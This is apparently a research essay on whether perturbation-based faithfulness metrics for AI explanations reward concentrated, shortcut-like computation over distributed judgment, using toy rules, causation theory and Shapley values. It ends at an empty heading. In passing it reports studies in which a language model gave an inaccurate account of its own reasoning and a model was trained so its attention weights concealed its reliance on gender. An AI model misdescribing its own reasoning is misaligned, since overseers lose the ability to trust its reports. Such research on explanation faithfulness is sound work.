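# Do faithfulness metrics favor concentrated reasoning over distributed judgment?

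## What faithfulness tests measure and why their design matters

In research on explaining AI models, faithfulness means how accurately an explanation reflects what a model did to reach its output. Researchers mostly measure it by perturbation. They remove, replace or alter some part (words of the input, components inside the model, or steps of its written reasoning) and record how much the output changes. An explanation scores well if removing the parts it ranks highest changes the output a lot.

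Suppose two models classify film reviews as positive or negative, and both correctly label this one positive: "A superb cast, a sharp script, and an ending I thought about for days." The first model answers "positive" if the word "superb" appears and "negative" otherwise. The second adds up the evidence about the cast, the script and the ending, and no single phrase determines its answer. Deleting "superb" changes the first model's answer to "negative". The second model's answer stays the same because the review still praises the script and the ending.

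Now suppose we have a fully accurate explanation of each model. The explanation of the single-word model lists only "superb", while the explanation of the other model lists all the praise in roughly equal shares. Deleting the top-ranked word changes only the single-word model's verdict, even though both explanations are accurate. Faithfulness scores may therefore systematically favor models that rely on a few decisive parts over models that make holistic judgments, which weigh many considerations together with none decisive alone.

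### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince people without accurately describing the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticizes researchers for conflating these two properties and argues for separate terms. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but wrong about the model, the judge relies on reasons that played no part in the prediction.

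*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey by Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), describes two extreme kinds of explanation. A printout of every number in the model would be perfectly faithful but useless to any reader. An explanation made by asking people which words they would rely on would sound right but have nothing to do with how the model works. The survey also describes a less artificial case involving attention weights, internal numbers that people often read as a record of which words mattered. Researchers trained a model to put very little attention on the words "he" and "she" while it still used gender to make its predictions. Anyone who took those weights as the explanation would have wrongly judged the model free of gender bias.

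Nobody can grade faithfulness by picking the explanations that sound sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out human judgment of explanation quality altogether, arguing that anyone who could tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also rule out marking explanations against correct answers, because a wrong prediction has a faithful explanation too.

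Faithfulness is a property of the explanation, so a model that follows a bad rule can still have a perfectly faithful explanation. In the example of the two film reviewers, the explanation "superb" is right to score highly because it is true, and it is useful because it exposes a bad rule. The problem comes if the other model's equally true explanation scores lower and someone concludes that the other model is less trustworthy.

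People act on such explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, mention a clinician checking whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence and a developer looking for the irrelevant cue behind a wrong prediction. In the United States, a lender that rejects a loan applicant must by law tell them the principal reasons. Lenders now use machine learning models, so someone has to extract those reasons from the models.

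### Why perturbation stands in for the model's reasoning

Looking inside a large language model to see how it reasoned is a difficult alternative, because the model computes its output through billions of numerical operations, none of which is labeled with its purpose.

Asking a model how it reached an answer is not a reliable way to find out. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a case in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, added 36 and 59. They found features that calculate alongside features that act like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60"). But when they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying the one.

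Finding a piece of information inside the model is not enough either, because models hold information that they never use. Lyu and colleagues cite language models that encode the tense and number of words even when these are irrelevant to the task. To learn whether the model used a piece of information, a researcher has to perturb it and watch the output. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) note that the computation is not directly observable, so researchers measure faithfulness through behavior. Without removing anything, they check how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Most of the scores in this field, however, come from perturbation.

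Jacovi and Goldberg note that tests which erase words rely on the assumption that each part of the input contributes independently, though they report this assumption without endorsing it. Lyu and colleagues add that deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, so the model's output may change because of the broken grammar rather than the missing word.

Faithfulness also has no agreed formal definition to check the tests against. Lyu and colleagues found that researchers tend to define it ad hoc, through whichever metric they use, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports much the same two years later. In practice, the design of the test determines what "faithfulness" means, and different designs can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

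### Input features, internal components and reasoning steps

The oldest tests perturb input features, which for text are words or fragments of words. The explanation under test is usually an attribution, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines as splitting one prediction into contributions from each feature, so that every word of a review gets a number. Dozens of methods produce such numbers, and they often disagree. The paper cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Perturbation tests are meant to show which ranking is closer to the truth. The best-known pair comes from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for models that mark the evidence behind their outputs. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's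 confidence when the tester removes the top-ranked words, and higher counts as better. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only those words, and lower counts as better.

Other tests perturb components inside the model, such as attention heads, which are units that move information from one word's position to another's. Ablating a component means switching it off or replacing its activity with an uninformative value. The simplest method sets its output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild* that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average activity of earlier ones, so they used an average over similar sentences instead. They were looking for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out one behavior. The behavior was working out who receives something in a sentence with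 two names. For example, after "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". They proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, an early language model. To test a circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behavior survives.

The newest tests alter a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. For example, when asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, a model might use the Pythagorean theorem to find the third side, 13 cm, then add the sides to get 30 cm. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut such chains off partway, or inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there. They took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had settled on it before it finished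 writing. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) test each sentence as a separate step. They delete one step at a time and count how often the answer changes (step necessity), then show the model one step alone and count how often it still gives the same answer (stand-alone sufficiency).

A chain of thought is both the explanation and part of the input, since the model reads its own steps as it answers. Deleting a step therefore changes the explanation and the computation at once. An attribution, by contrast, is computed about the model and is separate from the input that the tester perturbs.

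### Ranking explanations and ranking models

People put faithfulness scores to two uses, and much of the argument turns on which one is in play.

One use of faithfulness tests is to rank explanations of a single fixed model. For example, a tester might compare the scores of two attribution methods that explain the same film-review model on the same reviews. Whether the model relies on a few words or many, it does so equally for both methods, so a difference in score should reflect the explanations. However, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that perturbation metrics may unfairly penalize some methods, because testing one method's attributions can destroy more of the input's information than testing another's.

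The other use is to rank models. A tester applies a method to several models and concludes that one is more faithful, or easier to explain, than the rest. But the scores may differ because the explanations differ in accuracy, or because the models differ in how many parts they use and how they combine them. To measure how large the second effect can be, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, searched every possible ranking of the words in short reviews for the best score any explanation could get. This maximum averaged about 0.3 for one model and about 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to perfect for the first model and poor for the second. They also found eleven studies in leading machine learning venues that had compared models on raw scores of this kind.

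Faithfulness tests of written reasoning are usually meant to compare models. Lanham and colleagues reported that larger, more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks studied. Basu and Chakraborty compared 16 models and called the reasoning "decorative" when deleting a step rarely changed the answer and writing out the steps did little to improve accuracy.

### The argument in four premises

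Concentration is the degree to which a few parts contribute most of an output. It can be measured with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. The coefficient is 0 when every part contributes equally and close to 1 when one part contributes nearly everything. Distributed computation has a low coefficient because many parts contribute and none contributes most of the result. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on familiar data by using a cue that does not define the task. In a well-known example that Lyu and colleagues mention, models have to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, and they do decently on standard datasets while seeing only the second.

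The argument then runs as follows.

1. Faithfulness tests score the effect of removing or keeping a few parts. The evidence for this is in the definitions of the tests, and one has to go through them one by one. Some fit the description very well. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) takes a changed answer, after someone has altered the reasoning, to suggest greater faithfulness. For Barez and colleagues, a step is more trivial the more freely one can alter it without affecting the conclusion. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, deliberately give extra weight to large effects from small circuits. Other tests do not fit. A catalogue of metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes a family that compares the change an explanation predicts with the change that occurs. A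 small change, correctly predicted, does well on those.

2. The effect is larger when computation is concentrated. Derivations on toy models bear on this, because there the true contribution of each part is known, and so do experiments on trained models. The hard cases are parts that back each other up and parts that matter only in combination. Written reasoning poses a further difficulty: according to *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), tests that treat the chain as a whole do not directly show how the model's dependence is distributed among the steps.

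3. Shortcuts tend to be concentrated, and correct computation tends to be distributed. No derivation can establish this, since it is a claim about what models happen to learn. It takes experiments on models that are known to use a shortcut, with a measurement of concentration, and a comparison with models that do the task properly.

4. The scores decide which models and explanations people trust. This is a claim about practice, and the evidence lies in benchmarks, published comparisons, training objectives and rules for deployment. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and classed 217 of them as resting a central claim on the written reasoning being a true account of the model. The count shows how much depends on faithfulness. It does not show how many of those researchers consulted a score.

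Selecting for high faithfulness scores therefore favors models that rely on a few decisive parts, as many shortcuts do, over models that reach correct answers by combining many parts.

The argument depends on the third premise more than it may seem to. Without it, the first two show only that scores track concentration, and a concentrated model may be sound. Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe a model that predicts diabetes from patient records. It answered "yes" for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the rest, and it cited glucose as the deciding factor in its written reasoning. The model relies on one number, but a doctor would look at that number first too. A shortcut, on the other hand, could draw on dozens of faint cues at once, and a test that removes a few parts at a time might then give it a low score.

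## Concentrated, redundant and interacting mechanisms

When a tester removes a part that a model relies on, the result depends on how many such parts there are and how they combine. Their effects may add up, they may substitute for one another, or they may work only when all of them are present.

### Measuring concentration

Suppose each part contributes a share of the output and the shares add up to 1. The Gini coefficient is the average absolute difference between two parts' shares, over all pairs (including each part paired with itself), divided by twice the average share. With n parts, its maximum is (n − 1)/n, reached when one part contributes everything. This maximum is 0.8 for five parts and 0.999 for a thousand, so coefficients from models with different numbers of parts are not directly comparable.

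Entropy, from information theory, is an alternative measure. It is the sum of each share multiplied by its base-2 logarithm, with the sign reversed. Entropy is 0 bits when one part contributes everything and 2.32 bits when five parts contribute equally, so a lower number means more concentration. Another option is to count the fewest parts that together account for 90% of the effect.

These measures can rank the same mechanisms differently. Suppose two mechanisms have 41 parts each. In A, one part contributes 60% and the other forty contribute 1% each. In B, ten parts contribute 10% each and the other 31 contribute nothing. B is more concentrated by the Gini coefficient (0.76 against 0.58) and by the 90% count (9 parts against 31), but A is more concentrated by entropy (3.10 bits against 3.32). If the contributions simply add up, removing the top part reduces A's output by 60% and B's by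 only 10%. The result of a test that removes the top few parts therefore depends on the largest shares, and a high Gini coefficient does not guarantee that any single share is large.

All three measures also depend on how one chooses to measure contributions. Suppose a model's score is 10 points if A or B is present, plus 1 point if C is present. When all three are present, removing only A or only B leaves the score unchanged because the other is still there, while removing C lowers it by 1 point. Measured by single removals, C makes the only contribution and the mechanism is maximally concentrated, even though C accounts for only 1 of the 11 points.

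### Redundancy, pooling and interaction

In that example, A and B are redundant because each could replace the other. In additive pooling, by contrast, every part adds its own amount to a total, whatever the other parts do. Parts interact when the effect of one depends on which others are present.

Interaction has a simple formula. Let f(S) be the output when only the parts in a set S are present, and take two more parts, i and j. Their interaction is

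f(S + i + j) − f(S + i) − f(S + j) + f(S).

The interaction between two parts is zero if their combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects, positive if it is larger, and negative if their effects overlap. Redundancy is an extreme case of negative interaction, in which the second part adds nothing once the first is there.

A model can combine evidence additively in one output and redundantly in another. For example, a film-review model might give one point for each aspect of the film that the review praises, out of cast, script, ending, camerawork and music, and answer "positive" at three points or more. If a review praises all five, deleting the praise for any one of them lowers the score from 5 to 4 but doesn't change the verdict, because four points are more than enough. A tester would therefore find five equal contributions in the score but redundancy in the verdict.

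### Four rules over five cues

Four toy rules show these differences precisely. Each uses the same five cues, such as the five kinds of praise. All five cues are present, and all four rules give the verdict "yes". The table scores the cues on necessity and stand-alone sufficiency, as Basu and Chakraborty do for reasoning steps. Necessity is the share of cues that change the verdict when removed one at a time, and stand-alone sufficiency is the share that give "yes" alone.

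| Rule | Gives "yes" if | Necessity under single removal | Stand-alone sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-cue | cue 1 is present | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| All-cues | all five cues are present | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | at least three cues are present | 0 | 0 |
| Any-cue | at least one cue is present | 0 | 1 |

The all-cues, majority and any-cue rules each require at least k of the five cues, with k set to 5, 3 and 1 respectively. Each treats all five cues alike, so by any sensible measure of contribution none is more concentrated than the others. Yet necessity is 1 for all-cues and 0 for the other two.

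This is a problem for the argument's second premise, that removing a few parts has a larger effect when computation is concentrated. The all-cues rule is fully distributed, yet every removal changes its verdict. Redundancy protects a verdict against single removals, so a distributed mechanism scores low on necessity only if it has more support than the verdict requires.

Holistic judgment usually has more support than it needs, at least in clear cases. Majority is the closest of the four rules to holistic judgment, since it weighs all the cues and none is decisive alone. (Under all-cues, any missing cue acts as a veto.) Majority is also the only rule that gets zero in both columns, so a reader relying on these two numbers would conclude that none of the five cues affected the verdict.

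Now suppose the review praises the cast, the script and the ending but criticizes the camerawork and the music. The majority rule still gives "yes", by 3 to 2. Removing any one of the three kinds of praise leaves a 2 to 2 tie and changes the verdict, so each is now necessary, although the rule is the same. Necessity therefore depends on how close the case is as well as on the model. A tester will find that all of this model's "yes" cues are necessary or that none are, depending on whether the reviews are close or one-sided.

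A short explanation can describe a mechanism that isn't sparse. "Most of the cues were present" fully describes the majority rule, though the rule uses all five cues. For a review that praises everything, "it praised the cast, the script and the ending" is a sufficient reason for the verdict. Nine other lists of three cues are also sufficient, and each list leaves out two cues that the rule weighted equally. A sparse mechanism can also lack a short explanation. A model that reads only a postcode and looks it up in a table of a thousand unrelated entries relies on one input, but nobody could write its rule in a sentence.

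### Overdetermination in theories of causation

An outcome is overdetermined when it has more causes than it needed, such as a "yes" that needed three cues and had five. Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over what counts as a cause in such cases. They often start by asking whether the outcome would have happened without a given cause, which is also what a removal test checks.

David Lewis developed the best-known philosophical theory on that question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), Lewis held in 1973 that event A causally depends on event B if A would not have happened without B. He saw that some causes fail this test. Suppose two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. The dictator would have died even without the first assassin, because the second would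 have fired. Lewis therefore defined a cause as the start of a chain in which each event depends on the one before. The bullet's flight depends on the first assassin's shot, and the death depends on the bullet's flight, because by then the second assassin has already held back.

Chains do not help with the majority rule. The total of five depends on the praise for the cast, since without it the total would be four. But the verdict does not depend on the total being five, because four would also have given "yes". On Lewis's 1973 theory, then, none of the five cues caused the verdict. Lewis set aside symmetrical cases like this, where no process cuts another off. He thought people had no clear judgments about such cases, which made them poor tests of a theory.

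In 2000 Lewis revised the theory so that a cause is something that influences whether, when or how an event happens. The revised theory covers graded outputs. If the film-review model gives a confidence along with its verdict, toning down the praise for the cast changes that confidence, so the praise counts as a cause. Critics replied that the new theory counts too many things as causes. Rain in December that delays a forest fire from January to February influences when the fire happens, but few people would call the rain a cause.

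Courts have to decide such cases. In *Warren v. Parkhurst*, a 1904 New York case, 26 mill owners had discharged sewage into a creek. Each discharge was too small to do harm, but together they produced a stench that made the plaintiff's land useless. The court held: "No one defendant caused that injury. All of the defendants did cause it."

*Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) uses this case against the test in the Second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under that test, something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it, or if it was one of two forces that could each have done the harm alone. The second condition deals with cases like two fires that merge and burn down a house. But no single mill owner's sewage was necessary or sufficient for the injury, so even a refined version of the test counts none of the 26 owners as a cause.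 The two conditions match the table's two columns, and the majority rule scores zero in both for the same reason.

Wright's alternative is the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which develops an idea that Herbert Hart and Tony Honoré published in 1959. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. For example, the praise for the cast, the script and the ending is together enough for a majority, but the praise for the script and the ending alone is not, so the praise for the cast is a cause. The same argument works for each of the five cues. The existence of other sufficient sets does not matter, and *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) builds this into its formal version of the test.

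Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, objects in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that the test leaves "sufficient" undefined. In his example, Pamela drinks poisoned tea and is shot dead before the poison can work. Poisoning the tea and drinking it seem to be a sufficient set for her death, which would make the poison a cause. Wright answers that the set must also include Pamela being alive when the poison takes effect, but Halpern does not see why the set is insufficient without that. The toy rules avoid this difficulty because one can check every combination of cues. In a trained network, researchers have to decide what to leave in place when they ask whether a set of parts is sufficient.

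Halpern and Judea Pearl tried to remove the vagueness by writing the situation as equations, one for each variable, and asking what happens when someone overrides some of them. Under their original 2001 definition, something can be a cause even if the outcome depends on it only under some contingency, with restrictions to exclude potential causes that another cause cut off. Under the majority rule, if the review lacked the praise for the camerawork and the music, the praise for the cast would decide the verdict. The praise for the cast is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is each of the other four cues.

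A later, stricter version of the definition, in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), lets the analyst hold other variables at their actual values but not change them. Under this version, no single cue is a cause of the 5 to 0 verdict. Any three cues are jointly a cause, because removing all three changes the verdict and removing only two does not, and each cue is "part of a cause". Halpern considers it an advantage that this version distinguishes outcomes that needed every factor from outcomes that needed only one. For example, lightning and a dropped match are each a cause of a forest fire that required both, but they are only jointly a cause of a fire that either could have started alone.

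In another of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Which company counts as a cause depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill them. If it takes 120 kilograms, each company is a cause. If it takes 50, only the two together are a cause. If it takes 80, only A is a cause under the stricter definition. Under the older definitions, B may also be a cause at 80 kilograms, depending on whether A could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms rather than only 100 or none. Testers of AI models face a similar choice when they decide what to substitute for a part they remove.

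The NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl definition often agree. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gives conditions under which a formal version of the NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition, and these conditions hold in all the examples that Halpern and Pearl had considered. Andreas and Guenther (2022) object to the counterfactual approach, arguing that its way of handling overdetermination gives wrong answers elsewhere, for instance in "switches". In a standard example, an engineer sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, the tracks rejoin, and the train arrives as it would have anyway. It seems wrong to count flipping the switch as a cause of the arrival.

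Under the majority rule, none of the cues causes the verdict according to Lewis's 1973 theory, but every cue is a cause or part of one according to the NESS test and both versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition. A necessity score of zero is therefore weak evidence that a component played no role.

### Degree of responsibility

Counting all five cues as causes hides the fact that each "yes" cue matters more in the 3 to 2 case than in the 5 to 0 case. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* captures this difference by defining a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 6 to 5 win, each voter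 for the winner has responsibility 1.

In a 5 to 0 majority, two votes must switch to make it 3 to 2, the point at which one more switch would change the outcome. Each voter, or each cue, therefore has a responsibility of 1/3. Each cue has a responsibility of 1 under the all-cues rule and 1/5 under the any-cue rule, because under any-cue the other four must be removed before the last one matters. The measure ranks the three rules sensibly and still gives every cue some credit.

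The numbers add up to 5/3 for the majority rule and 5 for all-cues, so they are not shares of the outcome. They also don't reflect the size of a contribution. In an example from Halpern, one voter controls 1,000 votes and another controls one, and both back the winner. If the first voter could have split the 1,000 votes evenly, the second still has responsibility 1/2, because that one change would make the single vote decisive. Halpern calls the definition "admittedly naive" and discusses variants that weight the voters or count how many different changes would make a vote decisive. He cites some experimental evidence that people assign responsibility in roughly this way, and later work suggesting that they also consider the number of such changes.

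Chockler and Halpern point out that designers of fault-tolerant systems should ensure that no component has a high degree of responsibility for the outcome. A responsibility of 1/3 means that the system can survive the loss of any two components, as the 5 to 0 majority survives the loss of any two cues. A metric that rewards large effects from single removals therefore penalizes the redundancy that engineers deliberately build in.

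### Shapley values

Explanation methods for AI models more often use Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games. The calculation starts with no cues and adds them one at a time in some order, crediting each cue with the change in output when it arrives. A cue's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φ(j) = average over all orders of [f(cues before j, plus j) − f(cues before j)].

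"Yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Under the one-cue rule, the verdict changes when cue 1 arrives, whatever the order, so cue 1 gets a value of 1 and the others get 0. The verdict changes with the fifth cue to arrive under the all-cues rule, the third under the majority rule, and the first under the any-cue rule. Each cue is equally likely to arrive in any position, so every cue gets 1/5 under all three of these rules. In the 3 to 2 case, the three "yes" cues get 1/3 each and the other two get 0.

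Shapley values correct the main fault of single removal by giving credit to redundant parts, which in some orders are added before the parts that could replace them. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, illustrate this with a chain of three variables, where each passes its value to the next with some noise and only the last affects the outcome directly. Their Shapley values are 2/6, 5/6 and 11/6, in order, although the first two variables add nothing to a prediction once the third is known.

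Whether redundant variables should get credit depends on the question. Zheng and Raskutti want to know which variables a statistician could leave out, so they do not want to credit redundant ones. They replace each variable's average contribution with its minimum, so a variable counts as redundant if it adds nothing to at least one set of the others. This works if a variable that adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to a larger one. The all-cues and majority rules do not meet this condition. A single cue adds nothing when no other cue is present, but it decides the verdict when four others are present (under all-cues) or two (under majority). The minimum is therefore zero for every cue under all-cues, even though no cue is dispensable under that rule.

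Shapley values do not show a rule's threshold. The credit comes at the fifth, third or first arrival, depending on the rule, and averaging over the orders discards that position. Measures of concentration computed from Shapley values therefore omit the threshold too. The Gini coefficient is 0.8 for the one-cue rule and 0 for the other three, so it cannot distinguish a rule that any removal overturns from a rule that no single removal affects.

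Interactions recover some of the difference. The interaction between two cues can depend on which of the other three are present. Averaged over all possible sets of those three, with each set size counting equally, it is +1/4 for all-cues, where both cues are required, and −1/4 for any-cue, where either can replace the other. For majority the average is 0, the same as for a rule with no interaction, but only because positive and negative interactions cancel. The interaction is +1 when one other cue is present, because the pair completes a majority that neither cue could complete alone, and −1 when two others are present, because either cue would be enough.

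Shapley values also depend on how one divides the input into parts. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, argue that giving a model the temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit should not change which factor an explanation ranks as important. In practice, duplicated features can inflate or redistribute Shapley attributions. For example, suppose the one-cue toy rule gains an exact copy of cue 1, and either copy can give "yes". Each copy now gets 1/2, and the Gini coefficient falls from 0.8 to 0.67, so the rule counts as less concentrated even though it still relies on the same single fact.

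### Missed causes in neural networks

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that research on the inner workings of neural networks assumes the counterfactual theory of causation and inherits its weaknesses, including the problem of overdetermination. Suppose that two neurons each push a third close to its maximum. When both are active, switching off either one barely changes the third, so a researcher who tests neurons one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Lewis thought that overdetermined effects were fairly rare in general, but Mueller expects redundancy to be common in neural networks, since engineers can remove many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, without losing much performance.

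A related problem arises when one component takes over only after another fails, as backup components in language models do. Ablation detects the active component, but it detects the backup only after the active one has been removed.

Mueller argues that the causes missed by a fast search may not be random, which would make them harder to accept as a tradeoff for speed. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, one-at-a-time tests will systematically miss those kinds. This possible bias is the part of the argument most relevant to whether faithfulness metrics favor concentrated reasoning.

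The toy rules support Mueller's argument. Removing one cue at a time identifies the one cause in the one-cue rule and all five in the all-cues rule, but none of the five in the majority or any-cue rules. Mueller proposes injecting components as well as ablating them, which means switching on a component that was off and counting it as a cause if the behavior appears. Injecting a cue when no others are present tests whether that cue is sufficient on its own. This recovers all five cues in the any-cue rule but none in the majority rule, because one cue out of five is still a minority. The combined test therefore fails on the majority rule, just as the Restatement's test fails on the mill owners.

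The remedy works better with varied inputs, which Mueller also recommends. Under majority rule, a cue decides the verdict when exactly two of the other four are present, which happens in 6 of their 16 possible combinations. Under the all-cues or any-cue rule, it decides in only 1 of the 16. If the cues varied independently, causes would be easier to find under majority rule than under the other two. But real cues tend to agree (a review that praises the cast is more likely to praise the script), so evenly balanced cases may be scarce.

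Another solution is to remove several parts at once. With five cues, removing any three reveals the majority rule, but a vote of 1,001 to 0 would require removing 501. Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, so Mueller suggests a compromise, a greedy search that picks the most effective component at each step. With a 5 to 0 majority, however, the search has nothing to guide its first two steps, because every removal at those steps has zero effect on the verdict.

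A graded output helps. Suppose the model turns its points into a confidence with a logistic curve, the S-shaped function that many classifiers use, centered at 2.5 points. With a moderately steep curve, five points give a confidence of 99.3% and four give 95.3%, so removing a cue lowers confidence by 4 percentage points. With three points, removing a cue lowers confidence from 73% to 27%, or by 46 percentage points, even though the cue adds one point of evidence in both cases. Mueller notes that researchers often keep only the components whose effect exceeds some cutoff. With a cutoff of 10 percentage points, they would keep this cue in the three-point case and discard it in the five-point case.

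Mueller concedes that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, although others had shown that it was possible. When several components push a network toward the same output, their effects often add up, so each makes a measurable difference. If this is usually the case, testers miss causes mainly when they ignore small effects or check only the final answer, as when they delete steps from written reasoning and count how often the answer changes.

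## Removing input features: scores that track concentration

Tests that delete words from a model's input usually record its confidence as well as its answer. They also delete several words together, so they can detect effects that single deletions miss. Even so, correct explanations of two different models can get different scores. For simple models, one can calculate exactly how much of the difference comes from concentration.

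### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

Suppose a model labels a review positive with 95% confidence, and an explanation ranks the words by importance. To measure comprehensiveness, a tester deletes the top-ranked words and runs the model again. If its confidence is now 40%, comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. To measure sufficiency, the tester keeps those words and deletes all the others. If the confidence is now 90%, the sufficiency score is 0.05. Write f for the model's confidence in its original prediction, x for the full input and r for the top-ranked words. Then

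comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency score = f(x) − f(r alone).

A good explanation scores high on comprehensiveness and low on sufficiency. Either score can be negative, because deleting words sometimes makes a model more confident.

The tester also has to decide how many words count as top-ranked. DeYoung and colleagues set this number separately for each dataset, at the average length of the passages that people had marked as evidence. They also proposed averaging the score over cutoffs at the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), after the curve that shows confidence falling as words are removed.

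Edin and colleagues use a version of AOPC without cutoffs. The tester removes all N words one by one, notes after each removal how far the output has fallen in total, and averages the N falls:

AOPC = (1/N) × the sum, for i = 1 to N, of [f(x) − f(x without the first i words)].

Removing the most important words first gives the comprehensiveness score. Removing the least important first, which keeps the top of the ranking, gives the sufficiency score, so a ranking's sufficiency score is the comprehensiveness score of the same ranking reversed.

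### Two correct explanations with different scores

Edin and colleagues apply these definitions to two toy models that each add up four features. All four features are present, and both models output 1.0. Because the models only add, the correct attribution for each feature is the amount it adds to the output.

| Contributions | Total falls, most important first | Comprehensiveness | Total falls, least important first | Sufficiency score |
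|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 | 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.35 |

Both explanations are perfect, yet the model that relies on one feature scores better on both metrics. Edin and colleagues accept that relying on few features may be a good property in a model. They argue that anyone who cares about this property should measure it separately, with entropy, and not include it in the faithfulness score.

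Their paper gives no general rule behind these numbers, but one follows from the definitions. Suppose that N contributions, none of them negative, add up to an output of 1, and that the output is 0 once every feature is gone. Sort them from the largest, c1, to the smallest, cN. If the tester removes the largest first, c1 is missing at all N steps, c2 at N − 1 steps, and cN only at the last step. So

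comprehensiveness = [N·c1 + (N − 1)·c2 + … + 1·cN] / N.

In the opposite order, c1 is missing only at the last step and cN at every step:

sufficiency score = [1·c1 + 2·c2 + … + N·cN] / N.

Adding the two lines gives every contribution the same weight, N + 1, so the two scores always sum to (N + 1)/N. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

[(N − 1)·c1 + (N − 3)·c2 + … − (N − 1)·cN] / N.

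This is the Gini coefficient, G. (Compare every contribution with every other. The largest is the bigger one in N − 1 comparisons, the next is the bigger one in N − 2 and the smaller one in 1, and so on, which produces the same weights.) It follows that

comprehensiveness = (N + 1)/(2N) + G/2

sufficiency score = (N + 1)/(2N) − G/2.

With four features, (N + 1)/(2N) is 0.625. The two models have Gini coefficients of 0.25 and 0.55, and the formulas give the four scores in the table. So for additive models with a given number of features, the score of a correct explanation depends only on concentration.

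DeYoung and colleagues also report scores for random rankings as a point of reference, but subtracting the random score does not make models comparable. In an additive model, a random ranking scores (N + 1)/(2N) on average, however concentrated the model is. Subtracting that from comprehensiveness leaves exactly half the Gini coefficient, which is itself a measure of concentration.

The effect shrinks as the text gets longer. If m of the N words contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, comprehensiveness is 1 − (m − 1)/(2N). A model that pools ten words scores 0.63 on a 12-word review and 0.97 on a 130-word review, while a model that uses one word scores 1 on both. In long texts, most steps remove words that neither model uses, which brings the two models' averages closer. Edin and colleagues suggest this is why correcting for differences between models mattered more for short texts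 in their experiments.

### Scores when features interact

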